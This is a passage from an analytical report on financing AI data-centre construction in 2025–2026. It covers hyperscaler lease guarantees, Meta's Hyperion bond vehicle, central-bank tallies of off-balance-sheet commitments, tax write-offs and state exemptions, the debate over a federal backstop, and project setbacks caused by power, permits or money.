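| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| All five | | 1,428 | 15.2 | 10.6 |

Epoch AI estimates that everything except computing equipment generally costs $12 billion per gigawatt, so debt probably covers most of the construction cost. The developers mainly contribute power connections, permits and equipment orders, which take longer to obtain than a loan. Money sped up construction in this case because Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several developers and could use the power connections those companies already had.

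The terms of Google's support vary by contract. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay what is owed and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return for this support, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf. The backstop for each building starts only when Fluidstack's ten-year lease on that building starts. Until then, lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to fund completion. They charge 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays and partly to the limits on Google's support.

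At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guarantees a small company's rent, and the bonds have the lowest investment-grade rating from S&P and Fitch. Its developer also sold bonds, about six weeks apart from River Bend's, for Beacon Point in Texas, where a hyperscaler rents the space directly. Beacon Point's interest rate was about 0.2 percentage points lower, according to Clifford Chance, which warns that the timing and the construction terms also differed. That difference amounts to $6.5 million a year on River Bend's debt. Bond buyers considered the guarantee almost as good as a hyperscaler's own lease.

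### Meta's Hyperion campus

Hyperscalers also use project companies for their own buildings. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of its Hyperion campus in Louisiana and Meta would own 20% (Meta, 2025). Each committed to pay its share of the total cost, about $27 billion, for the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash at the start. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, and received about $3 billion from the project company.

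Most of the money came from bond investors. According to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*, the SPV held $27 billion of debt and only $2.5 billion of shareholders' money, and the bond manager Pimco initially took about $18 billion of the debt. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* explains the A+ rating it gave the debt of the SPV, which is called Beignet Investor. That is one level below Meta's own rating.

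Meta's leases last only four years, with options to extend, while some of the bonds run to 2049, so the rating looks surprising. Bisnow, a property news site, notes that leases of this kind are rarely shorter than ten years. Meta makes up for the short leases with a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves early, it may owe a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth. Meta also bears much of the construction risk. According to *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, Meta pays for cost overruns beyond 105% of the budget and owes full rent even if the buildings are late, though it later gets credits for this.

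The arrangement cost Meta more than ordinary bonds would have. findvalue23 notes that the SPV pays 6.58%, while Meta's own bonds due in 2053 yielded 5.44%. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $310 million a year. Meta could still borrow directly, and sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds in the same month. Part of the extra cost buys the right to leave after four years. The rest is roughly what Meta was willing to pay to keep the debt off its balance sheet, which makes it one of the few available measures of how much a hyperscaler values its unused borrowing capacity. Meta also seems to have offered a higher rate than it needed to, since the bonds soon traded at more than 110% of face value, yielding less than 6%.

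It is debatable whether the debt is separate from Meta. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for especially difficult judgements, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). Moody's has warned that short leases combined with residual value guarantees can make a hyperscaler's obligations look smaller than they are.

### A similar deal nine months later

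In July 2026 BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, was marketing more than $12 billion of bonds for a Meta campus of about one gigawatt in El Paso, Texas. Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) reports that the ownership split was again 80% to 20%, but investors now wanted more than 7%. The final rate may have been lower than this asking rate. Capacity attributes the increase to a higher charge for project-specific risks, though a rise in government yields probably explains some of it. An increase of half a percentage point on $12 billion would cost Meta's vehicle about $60 million a year, which is small for a company that planned at least $130 billion of capex that year.

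Capacity also criticises these deals for financing chips that last three to five years with bonds that last about 25. This criticism is mostly wrong for Hyperion, where the $27 billion pays for buildings and long-lived equipment and the chips are a separate expense. The more serious mismatch is between the long bonds and the short lease. After the guarantee ends, any lenders who have not been repaid depend on Meta or someone else still wanting the campus. Anthropic's deal avoids the problem by putting the chips in their own SPV with a five-year lease.

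### Testing Epoch AI's conclusion

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint on frontier compute, at least in the near term. Anthropic, a young company, found lenders for almost $50 billion of infrastructure without having the cash itself, and both it and OpenAI have grown considerably since. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers by the end of 2028. If Anthropic pays on time, later lenders will have a payment record to consult, and similar loans could become larger and cheaper.

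The case is good evidence that lenders were not turning away large AI projects in early 2026. It is weaker evidence about smaller projects, because the study covers only deals that closed and Anthropic was among the most attractive customers available. A developer with a good site but a less well-known tenant could have found it much harder to borrow.

How far the method can grow is also uncertain. If 20 gigawatts cost as much per gigawatt as the first deal and had the same support, lenders would provide up to $690 billion and Broadcom would guarantee up to $580 billion. The real figures would be lower, since the first deal covered more than one gigawatt and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as Anthropic repays. But even half that amount would be ten times Broadcom's present guarantee. The platform will therefore need other guarantors, or lenders willing to rely mainly on Anthropic and OpenAI.

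On 17 August, within a week of Epoch AI's study, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Nvidia pays if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up a missed payment. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and declines over 20 years. The deal supports Epoch AI's argument that suppliers will use their own credit to back their customers.

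A backstop uses no cash, but it reduces how much more the guarantor can borrow, because lenders and rating agencies consider what it might have to pay. Google had more room to borrow when it backed the first of these sites. Since then, the free cash flow of its parent, Alphabet, has turned negative. At the end of June, Alphabet's guarantees for other companies came to $51.4 billion, including $43.8 billion of backstops for data-centre companies. That equals about three and a half months of Alphabet's operating cash flow. Alphabet could probably give more guarantees of this size, although each one would make its own borrowing a little harder.

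Broadcom and Google would also have to pay on their guarantees at a bad time for them. They would owe money if Anthropic could no longer afford its leases, most likely because demand for AI had been weaker than expected. Broadcom would then be selling fewer chips, and Google would have less cloud revenue and a less valuable stake in Anthropic. A guarantee from an unrelated company, such as an insurer, would be safer for lenders, but an insurer would want a much higher fee because it would not profit from selling chips.

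### The Federal Reserve's $3 trillion

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve added up such promises for the first time. Lichtenberg reports that it found more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Leases that have not started account for more than $1 trillion, and take-or-pay contracts and guarantees for more than $2 trillion. By comparison, the companies' recorded debt is roughly $800 billion.

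Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, called the total a "potential maximum nominal value", a more modest claim than most headlines suggested. "Nominal" means that future payments are counted in full, without discounting. Rent of $1 billion a year for 15 years therefore adds $15 billion, although it is worth only about $9.7 billion today at 6% interest. "Maximum" means that the Federal Reserve counts every guarantee as if the company had to pay all of it. At Hyperion, the total can include both Meta's rent and its guarantee of the buildings' value.

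The Federal Reserve did not publish a breakdown by company. Cape Fear Advisors, a research newsletter, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings for the period closest to the end of June.

| Commitment | $ billion | Largest amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet started | 1,140 | Microsoft 329 |
| Purchase and supply contracts | 1,930 | Alphabet 707, Nvidia 279 |
| Guarantees for other companies | 115 | Alphabet 51, Broadcom 29, Meta 28 |
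| Total | 3,180 | |

Guarantees for other companies make up about 4% of the total. The Nvidia guarantee in Ohio came too late for this count, and including it would raise the share to about 7%. Almost all the rest is what the seven companies have agreed to rent or buy for themselves.

Much of the $3 trillion is future spending that forecasts already include. When Alphabet pays for chips it has already ordered, for example, the payment appears in its capex. Adding the total to the companies' spending plans would therefore count much of it twice. The total is better evidence of how little the companies can cut if money becomes scarce. It is also growing quickly. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose 31% between June and September, if the figures for both dates cover the same kinds of contract.

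Guarantees are also more important to construction than their small share suggests. Fluidstack's landlords would have found it much harder to borrow $15.2 billion without Google's promise. Ordinary leases also support borrowing, since developers borrow against rent that Microsoft or Oracle has agreed to pay. The Federal Reserve is mainly concerned that such links could pass a weak company's losses on to a strong one. A guarantee can do this only after the tenant, the developer or the AI company has failed.

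### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

Two weeks later, the Bank of England published a higher figure of just over $4 trillion. Unlike the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion, it includes debt the companies have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Adding the roughly $800 billion of recorded debt to Cape Fear Advisors' total gives almost the same figure as the Bank of England's.

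The match is partly a coincidence, because the two central banks count different companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the Bank of England's six as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. The Bank's count leaves out the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The higher figure does not show that commitments grew by $1 trillion in two weeks. Neither central bank was estimating losses.

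### Circular financing

The Bank of England describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The circularity comes from hyperscalers and chip makers investing in their own customers. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of gross profit. But its cash has fallen by $4 billion, and it has in effect traded the chips for shares whose value depends on the developer's success.

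Circular financing is another way of paying for the build-out, since the chips it funds add to the world's compute. But it makes revenue weaker evidence of demand, because a sale the chip maker helped finance shows only that the chip maker believed in its customer. The ECB also warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge.

Large cloud companies and graphics-chip makers have together invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to a speech by Barr summarised in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). This is about a seventh of the capex that the four larger hyperscalers planned for 2026 alone, so most construction money comes from elsewhere. Barr considered the investments small for the suppliers but essential for the recipients, which will eventually need paying customers instead.

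Anthropic already has many. Its annualised revenue in May 2026 was almost half of that $100 billion, which is hard to explain by suppliers' money alone. But its build-out shows how many roles one supplier can have. Google makes the TPU systems, owns part of Anthropic, backs the rent at the five sites and has rights to shares in one of the developers. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose money in several ways at once, and Google does not present these as a single risk in its accounts.

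### Two customers behind many deals

The five sites, several developers and dozens of lenders in the Anthropic build-out all depend on payments from Anthropic, so the risk is less spread out than it looks. The Ohio campus that Nvidia supports and much of Oracle's expansion depend on OpenAI in the same way. Anthropic and OpenAI are both named as customers of the 20-gigawatt platform.

This means a second loan diversifies a lender's portfolio much less than it appears to. A life insurer might own bonds from Lake Mariner, a share of the TPU debt and a fund that lends to other developers, with Anthropic's payments supporting all three. Lichtenberg reports that insurers, high-yield bond funds and private-credit vehicles hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against such leases. Barr warned that investors may sell more when sentiment changes because "it is hard to know where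 risk resides". He was less worried about direct losses, since the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital.

Concentration also means the supply of financing could change quickly. Lenders now accept a lease from Fluidstack because they trust Google and expect Anthropic to grow. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue stalled, lenders would have reason to doubt every new lease that depends on that company, even at sites with power and permits. Projects that already have loans would mostly continue, but new ones would need a hyperscaler to sign the lease or guarantee more of it.

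A finished hall with a large power connection is valuable collateral as long as somebody else wants to rent it. If Anthropic or OpenAI defaulted, other AI companies would probably want less space too, so the collateral would protect lenders less than it seems to.

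## Government support as a source of money

A government can take on some of the risk that Google and Nvidia now carry for weaker tenants. It can also tax builders less, lend to them or their power suppliers, or buy their shares. In the United States, almost all the public money hyperscalers receive comes through lower taxes.

### The first-year write-off

Companies pay income tax on their profit and normally deduct the cost of equipment from it over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, lets them deduct the whole cost in the first year. This deduction is permanent and covers equipment acquired after 19 January 2025 (US Internal Revenue Service, 2026). Under the old version of section 168(k) of the tax code, the extra first-year deduction was due to fall to 40% of the cost in 2025 (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Statutory Construction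 of Section 168(k) Amendments*) and to zero for most equipment installed from 2027 (Crowe, *OBBBA Bonus Depreciation Notice Looks to TCJA Regs*).

Servers, GPUs, networking, cooling and power equipment qualify for bonus depreciation, with no limit on the amount, according to Compute Law Blog's *Bonus depreciation for AI data center equipment*. The building's structure generally doesn't qualify.

Suppose a company with ample profits buys $100 billion of servers and pays federal tax at 21%. If it deducts the whole cost at once, its tax bill falls by $21 billion that year. If it deducts $20 billion a year for five years, its bill falls by $4.2 billion a year, for the same total of $21 billion. The immediate deduction therefore gives it $16.8 billion more cash in the first year and $4.2 billion less in each of the next four. The last two columns of the table show what happens if it buys the same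 amount every year.

| Year | Extra cash from one purchase, $ billion | Extra cash if it buys every year | Total tax postponed if it buys every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| 2 | −4.2 | 12.6 | 29.4 |
| 3 | −4.2 | 8.4 | 37.8 |
| 4 | −4.2 | 4.2 | 42.0 |
| 5 | −4.2 | 0 | 42.0 |

At a 7% cost of capital, getting the $21 billion at once is worth $2.6 billion more than getting it in five instalments. The write-off therefore makes the servers about 2.6% cheaper, though it brings forward a much larger amount of cash. The ordinary tax schedule allows larger deductions in the second year than in this example, so the real benefit is slightly smaller.

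*How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) compares the postponed tax to an interest-free loan that can last indefinitely if a company keeps investing. In the table, the loan reaches $42 billion and stays there, so from the fifth year it brings in no new cash unless the company's spending grows. If the company stopped buying in the sixth year, its tax bill that year would be $16.8 billion higher than under the five-year method.

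### How much the write-off brought in

Microsoft saved close to $12 billion through accelerated depreciation in 2025 and Amazon saved $6.5 billion, according to Groz (2026), who cites an analyst at the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks. The news site Quartz puts Meta's saving at $5 billion. Wamhoff and Gardner, also of ITEP, give a total of $15.3 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and the car maker Tesla, which leaves at most $3.8 billion for Alphabet. The four larger hyperscalers therefore saved at most about $27 billion in total.

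ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) gives much higher amounts for the same four companies, totalling $68 billion, but these include tax breaks for research, exports and staff share options. Only the depreciation tax breaks depend on how much equipment a company buys.

The companies' operating cash flow already includes the tax savings. Amazon paid $8.3 billion of income tax in cash in 2025, down from $12.3 billion the year before, although the tax charge in its accounts doubled to $19.1 billion. Savings of $27 billion are large relative to the four companies' free cash flow, which was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, though small relative to their capex. Without the write-off, the companies would probably have turned to the bond market sooner.

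A company can't save more tax than it owes, which limits how far this support can grow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla paid only 4.9% of their 2025 profits in federal tax, according to Wamhoff and Gardner. Their figures imply that the four companies still paid about $15 billion, so even much larger purchases could not multiply their tax savings many times over unless their profits also grew. A 15% minimum tax on the profits that large companies report to shareholders can also reduce the benefit, although Congress exempted accelerated depreciation from it. Meta expected the minimum tax to cancel about $16 billion of its savings under the 2025 law, but a proposed Treasury rule on research spending may restore most of that.

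A loss-making neocloud gets almost nothing from the write-off at first. It can carry the deductions forward, but they may offset no more than 80% of its taxable income in any later year. It might benefit by renting chips from a profitable company that claims the deduction and charges less rent. Otherwise, the write-off gives the most cash to companies such as Microsoft, which can already borrow cheaply.

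### State exemptions and Virginia's audit

Most states compete for data centres with tax breaks, most commonly an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Virginia, which has more than 600 data centres, exempts operators that invest $150 million and create 50 jobs, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. The state legislature's audit commission found that the exemption saved companies $928.6 million in fiscal year 2023. It also estimated that the state recovered about 48 cents of each dollar of lost revenue, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. The net cost to the state was therefore about $480 million.

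The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia think tank, estimates that the cost has since risen to $1.9 billion for fiscal year 2025, about 900 times the original forecast. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* gives $1.6 billion. Outsiders can't easily check how much each company receives because Virginia does not publish the recipients' names or the amounts, according to The Center Square's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025).

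The state sales-tax exemption is worth more to a builder than the federal write-off on the same equipment. At Epoch AI's prices, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity needs $26 billion of computing equipment, and a 6% sales tax, the rate in northern Virginia, would add about $1.6 billion. The federal write-off on that equipment is worth about $0.7 billion, because it only postpones tax, whereas the exemption removes it permanently. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) records $32 billion of investment in fiscal year 2024, of which $21.7 billion was exempt. At a 6% rate, the exemption saved operators $1.3 billion, or 4% of their investment.

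In 2026 a Virginia Senate committee voted to end the exemption on 1 January 2027, and the industry warned that this could halt investment in the state. The final budget kept the exemption but added a tax on data centres' electricity use. According to Virginia Business, the state expects the exemption to cost $2.65 billion over two years, and the new tax will recover up to $1.2 billion of that, or almost half.

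The industry's warning is plausible for Virginia but much less plausible for the country as a whole. The Center Square reported on a review of programmes in 36 states, so a builder that loses its exemption in one state can look for one elsewhere. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, found that some states were considering limits on their exemptions while others wanted to expand them. The exemptions probably influence where companies build more than how much they build.

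Many counties and cities also reduce property tax, which a company pays every year on its land and buildings and often on its equipment. These savings come year by year, so they help a builder less with the initial cost than a sales-tax exemption does.

### Federal loans for power

The US Energy Department lends to energy projects and guarantees loans for them under the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The borrowers are mostly power companies. In July 2026 it completed a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas, where data centres are increasing electricity demand, according to *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026). The department has also backed a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply Microsoft's data centres, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*.

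If the Texas borrower pays one percentage point less in interest than it would on bonds, it saves about $33 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of the data centres. The loan matters more if it gets power lines built earlier, because hyperscalers can't always achieve that by spending their own money.

The government has a much larger role at the Ohio campus where Nvidia is guaranteeing payments for OpenAI. *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reports that the government controls the site's power and that Japan is paying for it under a trade deal. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, was helping to decide who would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also spoken to him about the site. The project totals 10 gigawatts and could cost more than $500 billion, including chips. Private lenders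 and Nvidia carry most of the financial risk, but the developer has access to power it didn't have to finance.

Federal money for chips goes mainly to factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provides grants and a tax credit for companies that make chips in the United States, and the 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35% of the investment. OpenAI proposed that AI data centres and related equipment also qualify for manufacturing incentives, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. If the 35% credit applied to everything in a one-gigawatt site, it would pay $13.3 billion of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site would cost. Unlike the write-off, the credit would directly reduce the cost. As of December 2026, Congress is not known to have agreed to the proposal.

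### Governments as shareholders

Government equity investment has so far gone more to chip makers than to data centres. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already promised. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that President Trump spoke favourably in June 2026 about partial public ownership of AI companies. In July, Moon (2026) described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* an idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that leading AI companies should each give the country 5% of their shares. Altman's idea would bring builders no money, because the companies would give the shares away.

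Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings, do provide new money. MGX, an investment company owned by Abu Dhabi, was one of the first shareholders in Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. In October 2025 MGX also joined BlackRock and others in a $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers. Most of the price in such a purchase goes to the previous owners rather than to construction. Gulf funds can wait longer for a return than most bond funds, but they still expect one, so their money is closer to private investment than to a subsidy.

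The Chinese state intervenes more directly in supply. Its third national chip fund started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, and in 2025 some local governments reduced electricity bills for data centres that used Chinese chips. American export controls keep the best foreign chips out of China, so much of this money goes towards Chinese replacements. Until new chip factories are running, extra state money can't buy much more compute.

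### The dispute over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks, private equity and government to pay for its infrastructure. The Edge Singapore reports that Friar said the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". Such guarantees could "really drop the cost of the financing", according to Stocktwits' *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*.

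Friar was right that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing, at least for weak borrowers. A company whose bonds yield 15%, as CoreWeave's did a year later, would pay about $9.8 billion a year for a gigawatt. A federal guarantee would let it borrow at about the rate Microsoft pays. At 5.5%, the yearly cost would fall by a quarter, to about $7.3 billion. The same guarantee would save Microsoft almost nothing. The companies that would gain most from a guarantee are therefore those most likely to default and leave the government to repay their lenders.

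Friar withdrew the remark that night, writing that "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" (Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the country had at least five major developers of advanced AI and that if one failed, others would replace it (Newsio, 2025). Altman also said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. A day later officials said there were no plans to consider a backstop (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

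Opponents of a rescue were not reassured. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House on 18 November to ask about its plans (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI*, 2025). In January 2026 four senators wrote to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, about AI companies' growing reliance on "complex and opaque debt markets" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). In October Bessent dismissed the idea that the AI boom posed systemic risks to the economy (Ruberry, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*, 2026). He had also refused AI developers a "liability shield" in September, but that concerned legal responsibility for harm done by AI, not their debts (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, 2026).

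As of early December 2026, the federal government is not known to have guaranteed any hyperscaler's data-centre debt, but it has made private borrowing easier in other ways. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) report in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that in August the SEC exempted some data-centre bonds from important rules on securitisation, the packaging of loans or rents into bonds. They call this part of a "covert bailout", a term the law professor Cheryl Block used for help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They also apply it to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill with energy and permitting measures that the Senate passed in November and sent to the House. The term fits the SEC's exemption better than the bill, because faster permits help a company that can already pay for its data centres but don't repay anyone's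 debts.

### The public share of capex

A rough estimate for 2026 can use capex of $730 billion, the middle of the range that the four larger companies planned to spend. The low estimate assumes that the write-off saves them no more than the $27 billion it saved in 2025. The high estimate assumes that it saves them 9% of capex, an upper limit on its share in 2025. The four companies spent $130.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier (West, 2026, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee), so they were spending at a rate of about $306 billion a year in early 2025. Savings of $27 billion are 9% of that, but the true share was lower because capex rose during 2025.

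The estimate for state exemptions assumes that equipment makes up two-thirds of capex, that it would otherwise be taxed at 6%, and that between half and all of it is exempt from sales tax. The loans are the two from the Energy Department, although the power companies borrowed the money and did not receive all of it in 2026.

| Support | $ billion | Share of capex |
|---|---|---|
| Federal write-off | 27–66 | 4–9% |
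| State sales-tax exemptions | 15–29 | 2–4% |
| Energy Department loans | 0–4 | Under 1% |
| Federal guarantees or shares for data centres | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 42–99 | 6–14% |

Public measures thus supply roughly a tenth of the cash. Their lasting value is lower, about 4% to 6% of capex, because the companies must eventually pay most of the tax that the write-off postpones. Some equipment is outside the United States and gets neither benefit, so the upper ends of these ranges are probably too high.

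### Faster building or a transfer from taxpayers

Supporters of the write-off say it encourages investment. Quartz reports that Trump called accelerated depreciation "the most important thing in the whole tax cut in terms of pure economics". The White House's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Is Igniting an American Business Boom* (2025) quotes companies that welcome the law. One of them is Johnson & Johnson, whose finance chief said the law gave certainty to a $55 billion commitment that the company had "previously announced", which suggests that the law did not prompt that investment.

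Wamhoff and Gardner think the write-off most likely rewards companies for investments they would have made anyway. This is clearest for equipment bought before the law existed, because the tax break can't have caused those purchases. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), the write-off for them cost the government $16 billion in 2025. A 2.6% discount on new equipment should encourage some extra building, but that incentive is small compared with the fear of being late, which executives give as their reason to build. The companies that get most of the cash also have the least trouble raising it elsewhere.

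The strategic argument for government support is stronger for things that private companies can't easily buy. A government may want more domestic computing capacity than is profitable, such as for defence, or it may be able to get a power line built sooner than a hyperscaler can. Neither reason justifies a guarantee for data centres that Microsoft or Amazon would build without one. A guarantee is easiest to justify for a site that already has power and a customer but whose owner can't borrow at a tolerable rate, though a financially stronger company could often take over such a site.

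A guarantee also costs taxpayers more than the first year's budget may show. If the government guaranteed $100 billion of debt as risky as Oracle's without charging a fee, it would be giving away protection worth $2.75 billion a year at October 2026 prices, though it might not pay out any cash for years. As with Broadcom's and Google's guarantees, it would probably have to pay at a bad time, when tax revenue from the AI industry was falling. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites the 19th-century railways as the precedent for leaving risk with the public and profit with private owners, and argues that public support should come with conditions, such as an obligation to serve competing customers on equal terms.

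The government could instead let the owners fail and take over their computers. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes that Congress build a public cloud from data centres stranded by a crash. Shareholders and lenders would still bear losses. This would preserve existing compute but would not finance new sites during the boom.

Opposition to a rescue comes from both left and right. In *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), the Revolving Door Project urges Democrats to rule out public funds under any circumstances. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, criticises Republicans for drifting towards another "too big to fail". A government may still find a promise to withhold public funds hard to keep in a crisis, and lenders who expected a rescue would accept lower interest rates. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15%,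 so investors were probably not counting on a rescue for the neoclouds.

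## Whether money caused the delays and cuts

In October 2026 Microsoft reduced its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, citing late deliveries. Ten months earlier, Oracle's usual financier had declined to fund a data centre in Michigan. Lenders' doubts explain Oracle's setback but probably not Microsoft's cut. Cases like these are more direct evidence than bond yields of whether financing limits construction, because they show what a particular project lacked.

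### What each cause predicts

A shortage of power, chips or equipment leaves suppliers with long order backlogs, raises component prices and makes customers wait for capacity. When money is scarce, builders cancel orders, suppliers are left with unsold stock and prices fall. In that case, builders with weak credit slow down first, while Microsoft and Alphabet keep building.

Some of these signs fit both causes. Customers also wait when a developer can't find a lender, so their waiting is evidence against weak demand but doesn't show what is in short supply. Chips can sit in a warehouse because their owner has no money to finish a building, or because the finished building has no power. The clearest sign of a money shortage would be a finished building that has power and a waiting customer but stays empty because nobody will pay for the chips.

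Financially weak builders may also be the first to slow down when equipment is scarce, because suppliers have good reason to serve large, regular customers before a start-up, and young companies have less experience with permits and cooling systems. The order of events can help show whether money caused a delay. It probably didn't if lenders had committed their money beforehand, but it probably did if the site had power and permits while the builder was still looking for lenders. A richer company stepping in also suggests that money was the problem, since a site without electricity would be of little use to it.

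### Nine setbacks

The table lists nine setbacks from December 2025 to October 2026. They are not fully independent, because IREN, Nebius and Nscale, the neoclouds in rows two to four, were all building for Microsoft.

| Company and plan | Size | Date | Stated cause | Independent evidence | Did others take over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2026 capex plan | $5 billion cut | October 2026 | Late capacity from other companies | Satellite images of suppliers' sites | No, deliveries moved to early 2027 |
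| IREN, Horizon 4, Texas | One of four data centres in a $9.7 billion contract | October 2026 | Equipment shortage at an earlier building | No backup generators or cooling on site | No |
| Nebius, New Jersey | About 140 megawatts | Autumn 2026 | None known | Permit problems and a regulator's fine | No |
| Nscale, Loughton, England | 50 megawatts | October 2026 | No grid power until the 2030s | Grid officials' reported reply | No new tenant known |
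| Oracle, Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.45 gigawatts | September 2026 | Possible delay in getting power | State official rejected part of the plans | No, Oracle is still the tenant |
| Oracle, Port Washington, Wisconsin | $15 billion | August 2026 | None, the utility reports no delay | Regulators restarted approval of a power line | No |
| Oracle, Saline Township, Michigan | More than 1 gigawatt | December 2025 | Developer preferred another investor | Months of negotiation and 7.5% interest | Blackstone and Pimco supplied the money |
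| Firmus, share sale | $5 billion | October 2026 | Market volatility | Lukewarm demand at almost three times August's valuation | No, it is seeking private money |
| TensorWave, data hall in Texas | $6.5 billion lease | October 2026 | None known | No construction money by 30 October | No |

The main problem was power, permits or equipment in the first six cases and money in the last three. The count probably understates the role of money, because a developer that never finds a lender seldom makes the news.

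Local opposition is another cause, and it does not fit neatly into either category. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects alongside the 96 large sites that Epoch AI tracks. It also cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed AI data centres in their local area. Opposition often appears as a power problem because residents can challenge a power line or generator permit more easily than a project's financing.

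### Microsoft's late suppliers

Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds. Several contracts for GPU capacity slipped from 2026 into the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster then, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Because Microsoft's headline capex includes new finance leases, a late supplier can reduce the figure even if Microsoft's orders haven't changed. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the $5 billion cut corresponds to about 130 megawatts, so one or two late sites could explain all of it.

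Microsoft did not name the suppliers. The research firm Aterio tried to identify them from satellite images, and ServerNews summarises its findings. On 21 October, IREN's Horizon 4 had neither backup generators nor cooling systems, so it might not be ready by the end of the year. IREN had earlier blamed a shortage of equipment for a delay at Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August. In New Jersey, DataOne is building a second site for Nebius under a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. DataOne had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose, and then for the fuel cells it wanted instead. Regulators fined it $1 million in September for running generators without permission.

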